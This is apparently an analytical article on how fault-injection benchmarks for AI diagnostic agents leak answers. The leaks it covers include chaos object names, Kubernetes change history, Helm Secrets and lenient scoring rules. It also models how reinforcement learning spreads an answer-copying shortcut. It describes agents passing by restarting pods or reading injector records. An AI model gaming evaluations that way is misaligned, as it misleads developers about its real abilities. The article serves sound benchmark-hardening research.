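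Relying on timestamps can also make an agent miss the answer. In one live trial by Kuvshinova and Jin, the fault was a wrong address in an environment variable of the shipping service. The agent opened the right deployment, but its tool cut off the output before the variable appeared. The validator then rejected the finding because it contained no evidence of when the fault began.

Datasets of recorded failures can leak the injection time. A method that compares metrics from before and after a fault needs a time to split them at. In a real incident, the best available estimate is the time of the alert, which may be several minutes late. If the method is given the exact injection time from the dataset, the split cleanly separates healthy data from faulty data, and the method never has to detect when the fault began. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, an agent that can see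 all three snapshots can get roughly the same information from the boundaries between them.

### Names that reveal the fault

People who run resilience tests give experiments descriptive names so that colleagues can recognise them. The sample experiment in the Chaos Mesh documentation is called `pod-failure-tikv`, after the type of fault and its target, the TiKV database. Litmus creates some descriptive names automatically. It begins the name of the pod that runs an experiment with the experiment's name, so a list of pods may contain one that starts with `pod-network-loss`. It names the result object after both the engine and the experiment, as in `nginx-chaos-pod-delete`. An agent that sees only this last name learns the target, the type of fault and that somebody planted it.

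Some tools put a telling name on the application itself. Open Data Hub's *ImageCorrupt* documents a fault that replaces a deployment's container image with one that doesn't exist. New pods can't download the image and enter ImagePullBackOff, as they would after a typo in a real release. But the default replacement is `registry.invalid/nonexistent:chaos`, and the kubelet normally includes the image's name in its event about the failed download, so an otherwise ordinary event contains the word "chaos". Test authors can avoid this by setting a plausible misspelling instead.

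Names are harder to hide from an agent than chaos objects because monitoring tools copy them. A pod's name appears in its events, its metric labels and often its logs, so a name like `broken-pod` reaches an agent whichever tool it uses.

HolmesGPT, an open-source diagnostic agent, has rules against such names in its tests. The rules are in *CLAUDE.md*, the project's instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which helps write the tests. They ban `broken-pod` and `crashloop-app` and recommend names with a realistic business context, such as `checkout-api`. A program that fills the disk should be called `training_pipeline.py`, not `disk_consumer.py`. Error messages must not reveal the simulation, as "Simulated processing error" would. Each test has its own namespace with a neutral name such as `app-177`.

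The file also requires authors to store test scripts in Secrets, the Kubernetes objects for passwords and other sensitive data, instead of ConfigMaps. It gives no reason, but the likely one is that agents read ConfigMaps during ordinary investigations and would find the script that causes the failure. Many agents, including Kuvshinova and Jin's, can't read Secrets.

A more debatable HolmesGPT rule tells test authors to rename a monitoring dashboard called "Node Exporter Full" to something like "E-Commerce Platform Monitoring", so that the agent has to find the right dashboard by its contents. "Node Exporter Full" is a popular public dashboard that many real clusters have under that name, and a competent engineer would recognise it. Renaming it makes the test stricter about search but less realistic as a test of diagnosis. The case for renaming a pod called `broken-pod` is stronger, because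 almost nobody would give a production service that name.

The same file recommends planting a unique code in test data and checking that the agent reports it, which proves that the agent queried the system instead of guessing. But anyone who reads the file's example code, `HOLMES-EVAL-7x9k2m4p`, can tell that the task is an evaluation. This matters little when the agent only has to retrieve a page, but more when it has to diagnose a fault that should look natural.

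Names outside the cluster are usually harmless. HolmesGPT's *Adding a New Eval* uses a test folder whose name, `80_pvc_storage_class_mismatch`, contains the whole answer, but the agent sees it only if it can read the test files. According to the guide, test authors can also override the system time, which affects how old the evidence looks.

HolmesGPT's rules suggest that its developers considered telltale names a real problem, but the file doesn't compare scores with and without such names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

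### Scenario 9 and the flooded home page

Scenario 9 in ITBench is a difficult case for any rule about names. It runs on the OpenTelemetry Demo, a demonstration web shop with built-in feature flags (settings that switch a function on or off without a new release). A service called flagd reads the flags from a ConfigMap called `flagd-config`. The benchmark creates the fault by switching on the flag `loadGeneratorFloodHomepage`, and the recorded root cause is the ConfigMap.

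Kuvshinova and Jin describe a run in which their agent correctly blamed `flagd-config`. The agent cited the flag's "on" setting as evidence and gave a propagation path from the ConfigMap to flagd and then to the front-end proxy, which receives the shop's web traffic. It scored 1.0 for the root-cause entity, reasoning and fault localisation, and 0.8 for the propagation chain.

There is a good case for calling this diagnosis. Engineers sometimes switch on the wrong flag by accident, and the setting causes the flood, so correcting it would end the incident. The agent also had to look in the right place. Kuvshinova and Jin argue that the result supports their design, which treats ConfigMaps as possible causes and makes the agent inspect settings as well as the services that raised alerts.

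The flag's name weakens that case because it identifies the load generator as the source, flooding as the mechanism, and the home page as the target. An agent that lists the flags and finds this one switched on can write a convincing explanation without checking the home page's traffic. The flag also fails the counterfactual test, because a real flood might come from bots or a popular sale, and no real shop needs a switch for flooding its own home page. The flag exists to cause the failure, so it is effectively an injector inside the application.

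The agent's path also suggests that the agent didn't fully understand the mechanism. The load generator presumably sends the flood, as the flag's name implies, but the path omits it between flagd and the front-end proxy. The agent still received full marks for its reasoning.

The run used the default prompt, which includes hints about feature-flag faults that may also have helped. Kuvshinova and Jin also ran their agent without the scenario-specific hints, and its average root-cause score over 19 scenarios, including Scenario 9, fell from 0.95 to 0.70. It solved the five Chaos Mesh scenarios either way, and its average on the other 14 fell from about 0.93 to about 0.59. Only some of those 14 involve feature flags, and the paper doesn't give a separate result for Scenario 9 without the hints, so it is unclear how much they contributed to this success. Even without the hints, parts of the agent's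 code contain constants specific to flagd.

The run shows that the agent can find a relevant setting, but it is weak evidence that the agent can explain a flood of requests. A stronger answer would show that requests to the home page rose sharply, trace them to the load generator, and then find the setting that changed the generator's behaviour. Renaming the flag to something like `lgMode3` would test whether the agent can do this without a descriptive name. The fault would be identical, and an agent that followed the traffic could still reach the flag, but one that relied on the English words in its name would probably fail.

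Kuvshinova and Jin propose a different change for future work, which is to make the affected service the correct answer in feature-flag scenarios instead of `flagd-config`. This would stop an agent from scoring simply by naming the ConfigMap, but it would not fully solve the problem if the agent could still read the flag, because "Homepage" strongly hints at the affected service.

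## Configuration differences and change history

Giving the flag in Scenario 9 a neutral name would still leave a clue, because the benchmark has to switch the flag on and Kubernetes records edits. When a fault is planted by editing configuration, the agent can read the faulty value and usually some record of the change. The value has to stay because it causes the failure. The record is a by-product of features that help engineers coordinate changes and undo mistakes.

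Many planted faults are configuration edits of this kind. SREGym's injectors can produce 3,623 combinations of a fault and a target, and 3,475 of these use Kubernetes-level faults that fit any pod. The scoring checklist of Clark and colleagues gives wrong ports, missing environment variables, a wrong image and a wrong memory limit as examples, and an injector can plant all of these by editing configuration. Hiding the injector's pod doesn't remove the records of its edits.

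ITBench's Scenario 16 is a simple case. In the OpenTelemetry Demo, the shipping service gets delivery prices from the quote service, whose address it reads from the environment variable `QUOTE_ADDR`. The benchmark sets this variable to `quote:0000`. Nothing can accept connections on port 0, so the shipping service gets no quotes. Kuvshinova and Jin ran their agent on this scenario but don't describe how ITBench makes the edit, so it is unclear which records of it exist. The examples below assume that the correct value was `quote:8080`.

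### The last-applied annotation and managed fields

When an engineer runs `kubectl apply` on a configuration file, kubectl updates the object and copies the file's contents into the object's `kubectl.kubernetes.io/last-applied-configuration` annotation. The next time the engineer applies the file, kubectl compares it with this copy to find deleted fields. Edits made in other ways don't update the copy. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, `kubectl scale` changes a deployment's number of pods but not the annotation.

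If the benchmark installed shipping with `kubectl apply` and the injector then changed the variable with `kubectl set env`, the deployment would contain the bad address in its live settings and the good one in the annotation. An agent that ran `kubectl get deployment shipping -o yaml` for any reason would see both. Kubernetes' *kubectl apply view-last-applied* documents a command that prints only the saved copy.

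Services and ConfigMaps can also carry the `last-applied-configuration` annotation. It is absent from objects created with `kubectl create` or overwritten with `kubectl replace`. It is normally also absent from objects installed by Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, because Helm sends its own requests to the API server. If the injector used `kubectl apply` with a faulty file, the annotation contains the faulty value and does not reveal the injection. A benchmark builder can get the same result afterwards with `kubectl apply set-last-applied`, which rewrites the annotation and leaves the rest of the object unchanged.

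The API server keeps another record, called managed fields, for every newly created object. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, each entry gives the name of the program that wrote a group of fields, the time, and whether it used an "Apply" or an "Update" operation. When a program changes a field's value, the field moves to that program's entry. The edit to shipping might leave this invented one:

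```yaml
- manager: fault-injector
  operation: Update
  time: "2026-09-14T10:19:40Z"
  fieldsType: FieldsV1
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:template:
        f:spec:
          f:containers:
            k:{"name":"shipping"}:
              f:env:
                k:{"name":"QUOTE_ADDR"}:
                  f:value: {}
```

The entry identifies the variable but doesn't include its old or new value. The agent can look up the current value in the same object. The entry also gives the time of the edit, which the deployment's age doesn't show.

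The manager's name matters most. A program can set this name itself; otherwise, the API server infers it from the User-Agent header, which identifies the client software. A script that uses the official Python library typically appears as `OpenAPI-Generator`, and `kubectl set env` appears as `kubectl-set`. A company's ordinary automation or an engineer working manually could produce either of these names, but not `fault-injector`.

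Agents are unlikely to see managed fields by accident, because `kubectl get` omits them unless the user adds `--show-managed-fields`. They are also less useful if the injector and the installer use the same name, since their fields can end up in a single entry.

### Old ReplicaSets and rollout revisions

A deployment controls its pods through a ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a given number of identical pods running. The deployment's pod template specifies the pods' image, ports and environment variables. Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains that any change to the template creates a new ReplicaSet and a new numbered revision. Kubernetes gradually replaces the old pods with new ones, then keeps the old ReplicaSet at zero pods so that someone can roll back to it.

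In a freshly installed application, each deployment has one ReplicaSet. After an edit to shipping, `kubectl get rs` might print this:

```
NAME                 DESIRED   CURRENT   READY   AGE
quote-6c9f7d5b84     1         1         1       22m
shipping-5d8b6f9c47  0         0         0       22m
shipping-7f4c9d6b52  1         1         1       4m
```

Only shipping has a second ReplicaSet, so an agent can identify the faulty service by listing the ReplicaSets. The command `kubectl rollout history deployment/shipping --revision=1` then prints the old template, including its environment variables, which the agent can compare with revision 2. Events expire after an hour, but Kubernetes keeps the last ten old ReplicaSets by default, regardless of age.

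The history has a column for the reason for each change, but it is empty unless a person or tool added an annotation, so an agent normally learns what changed and roughly when, but not why.

Many edits leave no revision. Changing a Service or a ConfigMap doesn't alter any pod template, so the edit to `flagd-config` in Scenario 9 wouldn't appear in the revision history. Scaling a deployment doesn't create a revision either. A builder can also erase the history by setting `revisionHistoryLimit` to 0, but this makes rollback impossible. Deleting the deployment and recreating it with the wrong value would normally remove the old ReplicaSets too.

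Kubernetes replaces pods gradually, which limits the faults that are practical to plant. If the new pods can't start, for example because of a typo in the image name, Kubernetes stops the rollout and most of the old pods keep serving customers. A wrong address doesn't stop the rollout as long as the new pods pass their health checks.

### Helm and version control

SREGym deploys its applications with Helm, which installs each one from a package called a chart and numbers each later upgrade as a new revision. The command `helm history` lists each revision's time, status, chart, application version and a short description such as "Upgraded successfully", but not which settings changed.

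Those settings are in Kubernetes Secrets, which according to Helm are in the application's namespace by default. In the Helm 3 design proposal, which Helm has since archived, each upgrade creates a new Secret with the new values and the complete configuration generated from them. Code Engineered's *Helm Under The Hood* gives the kubectl command that lists these Secrets and explains that Helm stores the data as compressed, base64-encoded JSON. Anyone who can read the Secret can unpack it with standard tools. According to an answer on Codidact, a question-and-answer site, Helm saves ten revisions by default.

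What an agent can learn from Helm depends on how the injector changes the cluster. An injector that runs `helm upgrade` adds an entry with a recent timestamp to Helm's history. One that edits the cluster directly adds no entry, but Helm's Secret still contains the original configuration, so an agent can find the edit by comparing that configuration with the live objects. In both cases, the agent must be able to read Secrets.

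Companies typically also keep their configuration files in version control, such as Git, as the Kubernetes documentation notes. A Git history is the most informative record of a real change because it shows who changed which lines, usually with a message explaining why. Benchmarks often lack this history. The agent typically gets a cluster and monitoring tools but no repository, and an injector that edits the cluster directly makes no commit. However, the demonstration applications are open source, so an agent with internet access could download the original files, and a model may have learned the quote service's usual address from them in training. It is unknown whether any diagnostic agent has benefited from this.

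If the agent has the original file, it can use `kubectl diff` to compare the file with the cluster. The command changes nothing but requires permission to create and change objects, so an agent with read-only access has to compare the text on its own.

### Three routes through Scenario 16

An agent that traces the failed calls starts from the errors at checkout. Request traces should show that checkout fails when it calls shipping, and that shipping fails when it calls quote. The agent then checks that quote's pod is healthy, looks up the port quote listens on, and finds a different port in shipping's `QUOTE_ADDR`. After perhaps half a dozen queries, the agent can explain why customers see errors and has ruled out a crashed quote service.

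Comparing revisions takes two or three commands. The agent finds the deployment with an extra ReplicaSet, prints both templates, and sees that `quote:8080` has become `quote:0000`. It then knows the component, the type of fault and the changed value without having looked at any failed requests. A careful agent would still check that the change explains the alert, but an agent that skips this check can still be right when the cluster has only one change.

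The remaining route is to run `kubectl rollout undo deployment/shipping`, which restores the old template. The agent doesn't need to know what was wrong with the new one. It doesn't even need to suspect shipping, because it can roll back every deployment that has an earlier revision, and in a fresh cluster only shipping has one. This earns nothing for diagnosis but could pass a mitigation test. Rollback is also reasonable in a real outage, when restoring service usually comes before explaining the failure, and Kubernetes' documentation recommends it for a bad update.

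Restarting shipping doesn't help, because the new pods receive the same bad address. Restarting with `kubectl rollout restart` also creates another revision by adding a timestamp to the pod template, so a plain `undo` afterward returns to a version that still has `quote:0000`.

The available evidence doesn't show that agents roll back blindly. In SREGym, Claude Code and Codex used `kubectl rollout` for 29–40% of their write commands, but Clark and colleagues describe these as restarts. Agents repaired the system in 22–62% of runs where their initial diagnosis was wrong. Clark and colleagues give two explanations: agents matched a familiar symptom to a repair that happened to work, or saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. In runs without noise, Stratus, a specialised SRE agent, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, which fits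 the second explanation.

Kuvshinova and Jin's results suggest that change history could improve an honest investigation. Their agent solved Scenario 16 on the snapshot but failed in two live trials. In the first, truncated output hid the faulty variable. Comparing the new ReplicaSet with an old one, if there was one, would have narrowed the search to the lines that differed. The new ReplicaSet's creation time would also have given the validator the start time it lacked. In the second trial, the connection to the trace store had silently stopped returning data. The agent mistook a valid service address for an error and blamed checkout while shipping was still in its queue. Checkout's change history would probably have shown that nobody had changed that address.

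### One recent change or thirty

When a system breaks, engineers routinely ask what changed. In the search-cluster outage that Jha and colleagues rebuilt for ITBench, a list of recent changes would probably have led to the cause faster than the alerts did. An agent that never looked at change history would be worse at diagnosis, and a benchmark that removed all such records would penalise agents that check them.

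But the same habit works far better in a benchmark than in production. Clark and colleagues observe that earlier benchmarks mostly inject one failure into an otherwise clean environment. An agent that finds the change there has often found the fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of production failures come from a change made in the past day, and that there were 30 changes that day. An agent that blames one of the 30 at random is right with probability 0.7/30, or about 2.3%. The same strategy is right every time in a planted-fault task with only one change.

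To do better in production, the agent has to connect a change to the symptoms. Suppose it has several independent checks, such as whether a change affects a service on the failing request path, or whether errors began just after the change. Suppose also that the true cause passes each check 90% of the time and an unrelated change passes 10% of the time. Each passed check then multiplies the odds that a change is the cause by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds start at 0.023/0.977, or about 0.024. One passed check raises the probability to 18%, two to 66% and three to 95%.

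| Setting | Changes in the window | Chance that a randomly chosen change is the cause | Passed checks needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Production, quiet day | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| Production, busy day | 30 | 2.3% | 3 |

Those three checks make up the diagnosis, but an agent can skip them in the benchmark without losing a point, so its score doesn't measure whether it can do them. On a busy day, blind rollback would mean undoing all 30 changes. That would fix the failure at most 70% of the time and discard at least 29 unrelated changes, possibly including security fixes.

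SREGym's noise doesn't make the change history more realistic. Clark and colleagues list restarts of unrelated pods, network delays and extra load on nodes, none of which requires editing a deployment's template. SREGym's problems with two simultaneous faults come closer to a realistic history. In one, a wrong port breaks a service that customers depend on, while a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring pod from starting. An agent that compared configurations could find both edits but would still have to decide which one was hurting customers.

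Nobody has measured how often diagnostic agents rely on a short change history, but one result suggests they don't yet search it systematically. SREGym's metastable failures, in which a system stays degraded after the trigger has gone, combine a visible application fault with a hidden resource limit. Clark and colleagues say that only inspecting the configuration reveals the limit, and agents almost never found it. A routine check of recent edits might have revealed the limit if the injector added it after the application was running, but the result shows little about change history if the limit was there from the start.

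### When a difference is a leak

A record that names the injector is a leak, even among many other changes. The invented managed-fields entry above is one example, and a change reason that read "wrong quote address for scenario 16" would be another. A real mistake would also leave a record of the edit, but without that name or reason.

A difference is also a leak when it is the only change in the window and the agent can count on that. The record passes the counterfactual test, since a real engineer who mistyped the address would also leave an old ReplicaSet behind. In production, however, the agent would have no guarantee that nothing else had changed. The fix is therefore to keep the record and change its surroundings, for example by adding unrelated edits as decoys.

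An original manifest is harder to classify, because production systems also keep old revisions. But a real previous revision often differs from the current one in several ways, such as a new image and a few settings, and it may have had its own faults. In a planted-fault task, the original is known to be healthy. A complete copy of the original manifests for the whole application should count as a leak, because the agent can compare every object and find the single line that differs, even if it doesn't know when the failure began. One old ReplicaSet among many, with ordinary differences between them, should not count as a leak.

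These rules don't cover the faulty value itself, which is always fair evidence. In Scenario 16, the value is so conspicuous that an agent could find `quote:0000` by scanning every environment variable for something odd, without using any history or tracing. A more believable mistake would be a port that the quote service had used in an earlier version. It would cause the same failure, but the agent would have to find out which port was correct.

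## How scoring rules reward a copied answer

An agent that finds a NetworkChaos object or an old ReplicaSet gains only if the scoring rule gives credit for something the artifact contains. For example, the creation time of a chaos experiment answers part of the question in one benchmark and none of it in another. Benchmark builders score diagnoses by matching labels, by measuring how many of the blamed components are right, or by having a language model compare the diagnosis with the ground truth. They score repairs by checking the system afterwards.

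### Matching labels and entities

The simplest rule compares the agent's answer with stored labels. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, the agent picks the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of allowed labels. In OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 recorded failures, the agent must also say when the fault began. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on OpenRCA and counted a diagnosis as perfect only if the component, the time and the reason were all correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a perfect diagnosis in 12.5% of cases.

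A NetworkChaos object contains all of these items, so an agent that could read one and copied it would get full marks under either rule. This doesn't imply that either benchmark exposes such an object.

Strict matching can favour copying. Clark and colleagues say that agents often report the right cause but fail because their wording differs from the label. An agent that reads the injector's record gets its wording from the same source as the scorer. In AIOpsLab's port problem, for instance, the injector's target and the expected answer are the same string.

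ITBench scores the root-cause entity, the object that the agent blames, by F1. If P is the share of the blamed entities that are correct and R is the share of the correct entities that the agent blamed, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If there is one correct entity, an agent that blames only that entity scores 1. An agent that narrows the cause to two suspects and reports both has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. With three suspects it scores 0.5. An honest investigation may only be able to narrow the cause to two suspects, but an agent that has read the answer has no reason to report more than one.

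In ITBench's Chaos Mesh scenarios, the correct entity is the chaos object itself, so the agent doesn't have to read the selector. ITBench also scores fault localization, the propagation chain and the reasoning, and these separate scores can expose a copied answer. For example, Kuvshinova and Jin's agent did much worse at localization than at naming entities. The reasoning score seems less useful, because on their 19 scenarios it equalled the entity score to four decimal places in two of the three runs they compared. The judge may tend to accept the reasoning whenever the entity is right. If so, the reasoning score is hardly an independent check.

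### SREGym's nine questions

The nine yes/no questions that SREGym's judge answers fall into three dimensions of three questions each. Clark and colleagues weight the dimensions equally, so the score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of "yes" answers for localization, characterization and scope. A diagnosis passes if S ≥ 7/9. The threshold ensures that no diagnosis can pass while missing an entire dimension, since that would leave at most 6/9. But a diagnosis can miss two questions in the same dimension and still pass.

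Suppose an agent in the shop finds the NetworkChaos object and submits "a network delay of 200 ms on payment". That answer doesn't mention checkout or the customers who can't pay.

| Dimension | Question, in short | Copied diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Does it name the component where the fault began? | Yes |
| | Does it separate the origin from later failures? | Yes |
| | Does it avoid blaming a healthy component as the origin? | Yes |
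| Characterization | Does it identify the injected mechanism? | Yes |
| | Does it give concrete details of the change? | Yes |
| | Does it avoid blaming the wrong type of fault? | Yes |
| Scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? | Yes |
| | Does it include every contributing or affected component? | No |
| | Does it describe the impact correctly? | No |

The agent scores 3/3, 3/3 and 1/3. The average is (1 + 1 + 1/3) / 3 = 7/9, which is exactly the threshold, so the diagnosis passes. A program that rounds the fractions could pass or fail it, depending on how it rounds. This example illustrates the rule and is not a result from SREGym, which hides its injector.

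A stricter threshold wouldn't help much. The agent would answer all nine questions correctly by adding "so checkout times out and customers can't pay", which it can infer from the alert. Requiring 8/9, or at least 2/3 in every dimension, would therefore catch only an agent that didn't repeat the alert.

An agent that investigates honestly can score lower than one that copies the answer. Suppose it traces the failed checkouts to the network in front of payment and describes the impact correctly, but blames a faulty firewall rule and gives no figures. It might score 3/3 for location, 0/3 for mechanism and 3/3 for impact, a total of 6/9, and fail. Failing it is defensible because it got the mechanism wrong, but it still did most of the diagnosis, while the agent that passed copied its answer without diagnosing anything.

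Some of the questions are about the injection itself, with one asking for the "injected mechanism" and another for details from the "injection logic". The hints to the judge also refer to the injector's method and parameters. This is harmless for most planted defects. If the injector sets a wrong port, for example, an engineer would report the same port. But the exact setting for a network delay exists only in the injector's records and the rule it creates, so an honest agent has to estimate the 200 milliseconds from response times. The judge would probably accept a good estimate, but only an agent that copies the setting can be sure of the number.

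Clark and colleagues tested the judge against a domain expert who independently labelled 100 diagnoses. The judge agreed with 95% of the expert's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90. Two other models agreed with the expert on 85% and 88% of the diagnoses. These figures suggest that the judge grades a diagnosis much as an expert would. They don't show whether it would detect a copied one, because its prompt contains only the ground truth, the diagnosis and the checklist. Two agents that submit the same sentence should therefore get the same score, even if one examined request traces for 20 minutes and the other ran a single kubectl command.

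### Restarting pods until the alert clears

Rules for scoring repairs also have weaknesses. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran their SRE agent on 18 ITBench mitigation problems. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved nine (50%), compared with 9.2% for ITBench's reference agent. But restarting the target pods was enough to clear the alerts in eight of the 18 problems.

Restarting a pod removed the faults in those problems, because Kubernetes replaced the deleted pod with a new one that the injector failed to match with its original target. ITBench judges a repair mainly by whether the alerts have stopped, so the restart counted as a success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work in reality, especially for persistent faults such as misconfigurations and hardware defects.

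This shortcut doesn't need a leak. The agent only has to restart pods and watch the alerts, without reading an injection artifact or knowing which service is at fault. Clark and colleagues conclude that a generic pod-restart loop could "solve" these eight problems. That seems right, although the evidence comes from a language-model agent that also tried many other things. Pod deletions made up about 15% of its mitigation actions in the eight problems. Another 44% of its state-changing commands were mistakes that it easily caught and fixed on a later attempt, such as switching to a program image whose name it had made up.

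The restarts also hid a difference between two versions of Stratus. The full version undoes a failed repair before trying another. When Chen and colleagues removed this step but still allowed retries, success on 13 AIOpsLab problems fell from 69.2% to 23.1%. On ITBench, both versions solved half of the problems. Chen and colleagues explain that restarts leave little to undo. A team that tested only on ITBench might have concluded that the undo step was useless.

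Restarting a pod is often a sensible repair in production. Chen and colleagues note that engineers can restore a service without knowing the root cause, for example by rebooting faulty software or moving work off a bad machine. It is reasonable in principle for ITBench to accept a restart, but a restart removes the planted fault when it might not remove a natural one. If a failing switch were slowing payment's traffic, a new pod behind the same switch would be just as slow.

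A stronger oracle checks more than alerts. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service ran the wrong program file. Every pod looked healthy, but 115 of the 117 test requests Stratus sent failed. After the agent corrected the file, none of 120 failed. SREGym's mitigation oracles check whether customers' requests succeed and whether the specific fault is gone. A restart that left a wrong port in place would fail such a check.

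An agent that could read the chaos object could pass even this stronger oracle, because deleting the object does restore the shop. SREGym's end-to-end score requires a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in the same run, but the agent could get both from the same object.

### Changing what counts as the answer

One remedy is to stop accepting the injector as the root cause. Kuvshinova and Jin propose making the affected service the correct answer in feature-flag scenarios, and the same rule could apply to chaos objects. In the shop, the correct answer would then be `payment`, not `exp-0417`. This would catch an agent that names the injector without finding out what it did. But an agent that reads the chaos object's selector would still find `payment` there. The change helps most with artifacts that don't identify a target, such as an idle injector pod.

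This remedy could also penalise good diagnoses. If a wrong setting in a ConfigMap breaks a service, the engineer fixing it needs to know about the ConfigMap. A rule that accepted only the name of the affected service would mark down the more useful answer. Benchmark authors would have to decide for each scenario whether the injected object is a plausible root cause or only part of the test setup.

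A benchmark could also require the agent to give the whole chain from cause to symptom. In the shop, the agent would have to explain how a delay at payment turns into an error page at checkout. The NetworkChaos object lacks most of this information. ITBench already scores such chains, and Kuvshinova and Jin's agent averaged 0.45 on them in the run where it scored 0.95 for the root-cause entity.

The main objection is that an agent can construct a plausible chain after reading the answer. It gets the end of the chain from the alert and the beginning from the leak. When checkout calls payment directly, there is no intermediate service to discover. For longer chains, the agent could look up which services call each other, or remember the layout of a public demonstration application.

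Language models can write such stories. Kim and colleagues found that in 71.2% of 1,675 runs, the agent interpreted the data in a way that sounded coherent but didn't reflect the actual values. Those agents hadn't read the answer and were usually wrong. An agent that had read it would find this easier, because its story would start from the right cause. It is unclear how often a judge would notice the invented links. In Scenario 9, a chain that left out the load generator still scored 0.8.

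Scoring chains also takes a lot of work. ITBench's method needs a detailed map of how each failure spreads, and Clark and colleagues consider this mapping error-prone and hard to scale. An honest agent would lose points if the map contained a mistake.

### Scoring the evidence and the investigation

A stricter version of the chain rule would make the agent cite an observation for each step, such as a request trace in which payment took 300 milliseconds. The scorer could then check that the trace exists and supports the claim. Kuvshinova and Jin's agent has a similar check. Its validation stage rejects a root cause unless the cited fault signal matches a record the agent observed, and it requires support from request traces when the evidence is a metric alert.

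Such a check would catch invented evidence, which seems hard to prevent by instruction alone. When Kim and colleagues added warnings about common mistakes to an agent's prompt, the agent acknowledged the warnings but kept misreading the data at a similar rate. They recommend outside checks instead, such as separate verification modules.

But a chaos object is a real observation too. Validation was active in all of Kuvshinova and Jin's reported snapshot runs, and their agent still solved the five Chaos Mesh scenarios in which the injected object was the answer. To prevent this, the rule would have to reject the injector's own records as evidence. Whoever writes the benchmark would need a complete list of those records, including events, log lines and copies in the metric store.

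An agent could also read the answer first and then look for acceptable evidence. In the shop, it would need to find only one slow request to payment. This is still better than blind copying, because checking a suspicion is part of diagnosis, and an agent that looked at the trace might discover that the chaos object was left over from an earlier task. But the agent would have skipped the search through dozens of healthy services, which is usually the harder part.

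The most thorough remedy is to score the investigation itself. *Cloud-OpsBench* records every tool call and its result, and compares them with an evidence graph for the case. The graph shows the facts the agent has to establish, called milestones, and which of them depend on others. In one case, customers report failed payments because a database has become read-only. A sound investigation would look up the payment service's dependencies, choose the order service, and find rejected writes in its logs. The graph can accept different evidence for the same fact, so the agent doesn't have to follow a fixed list of commands.

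GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. No model exceeded 78% accuracy on the first application or 68% on the second, so at least 42% of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on each lacked complete evidence. Another experiment used the same model with different agent designs. Accuracy stayed similar, but the share of investigations with complete evidence varied substantially.

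This doesn't prove that GPT-5 used a leak. It may have recognised a familiar pattern, or guessed well from partial evidence and the list of allowed fault types. An experienced engineer does the same when a log line makes the cause obvious, and would lose points for stopping early under a strict process score. The graphs also take work to build for each case. They suit a snapshot with a fixed set of tools better than a live cluster where an agent can run almost any command.

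Process scoring doesn't fully prevent copying either. An agent that already knows the answer can run the expected queries in a sensible order and reach every milestone. It might look more efficient than an honest agent because it would never follow a wrong lead. Since the recorded tool calls show the order of events, a scorer could count only the evidence that the agent collected before it first saw the leak. But the scorer would have to recognise the leak in the tool output, and in a snapshot, anyone who can do that can delete the leak before the agent starts.

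## Why reinforcement learning finds these shortcuts

A test that accepts copied answers inflates scores only if agents copy. Training on the same tasks with the same scoring rule can turn occasional copying into the agent's usual approach.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an oracle gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the result, such as whether the diagnosis matches the ground truth. A correct diagnosis copied from a leaked artifact therefore receives the same reward as one the model reached by investigating the fault.

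### One group of 16 attempts

A common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a diagnostic agent tries to diagnose the shop's payment delay 16 times, earning 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. In 15 attempts, it investigates without seeing the leaked answer and gets six diagnoses right. In the other attempt, it happens to list the chaos objects and copies the answer from them.

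Seven of the 16 attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.4375. Each success is 0.5625 above the average and each failure is 0.4375 below it. The totals for the two strategies are

honest diagnosis: 6 × 0.5625 − 9 × 0.4375 = −0.5625

shortcut: 1 × 0.5625 = +0.5625.

The algorithm reinforces each successful honest attempt as strongly as the copied one. But it also discourages the nine honest attempts that failed, so overall the agent becomes less likely to diagnose honestly and more likely to use the shortcut. This happens whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to cheat.

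### From 2% of attempts to more than half

A simple mathematical model with hypothetical numbers shows how quickly the shortcut can spread. Suppose the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, honest diagnosis succeeds 40% of the time, and the untrained agent tries the shortcut in 2% of its attempts.

The probability that a group of 16 contains at least one shortcut is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28.

One update usually draws on many groups. With 64 tasks and 16 attempts at each, about 20 of the 1,024 attempts would use the shortcut, and the chance that none did would be about one in a billion.

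In a standard simplified model of learning, each update multiplies the probability of a strategy by the exponential of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of the shortcut against honest diagnosis therefore grow by a factor of

exp(0.95) / exp(0.40) = exp(0.55) ≈ 1.73

per update. The odds start at 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. They reach even after ln(49)/0.55 ≈ 7.1 updates, so the shortcut passes one half on the eighth.

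| Updates | Attempts that use the shortcut | Average score | Honest attempts in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 41% | 15.7 |
| 4 | 16% | 49% | 13.5 |
| 8 | 62% | 74% | 6.0 |
| 12 | 94% | 92% | 1.0 |

The average score more than doubles, although the agent's honest diagnoses are no better than before. A developer who watched only the average score would think the training run had succeeded. The last column shows that the agent also gets less and less practice at diagnosis.

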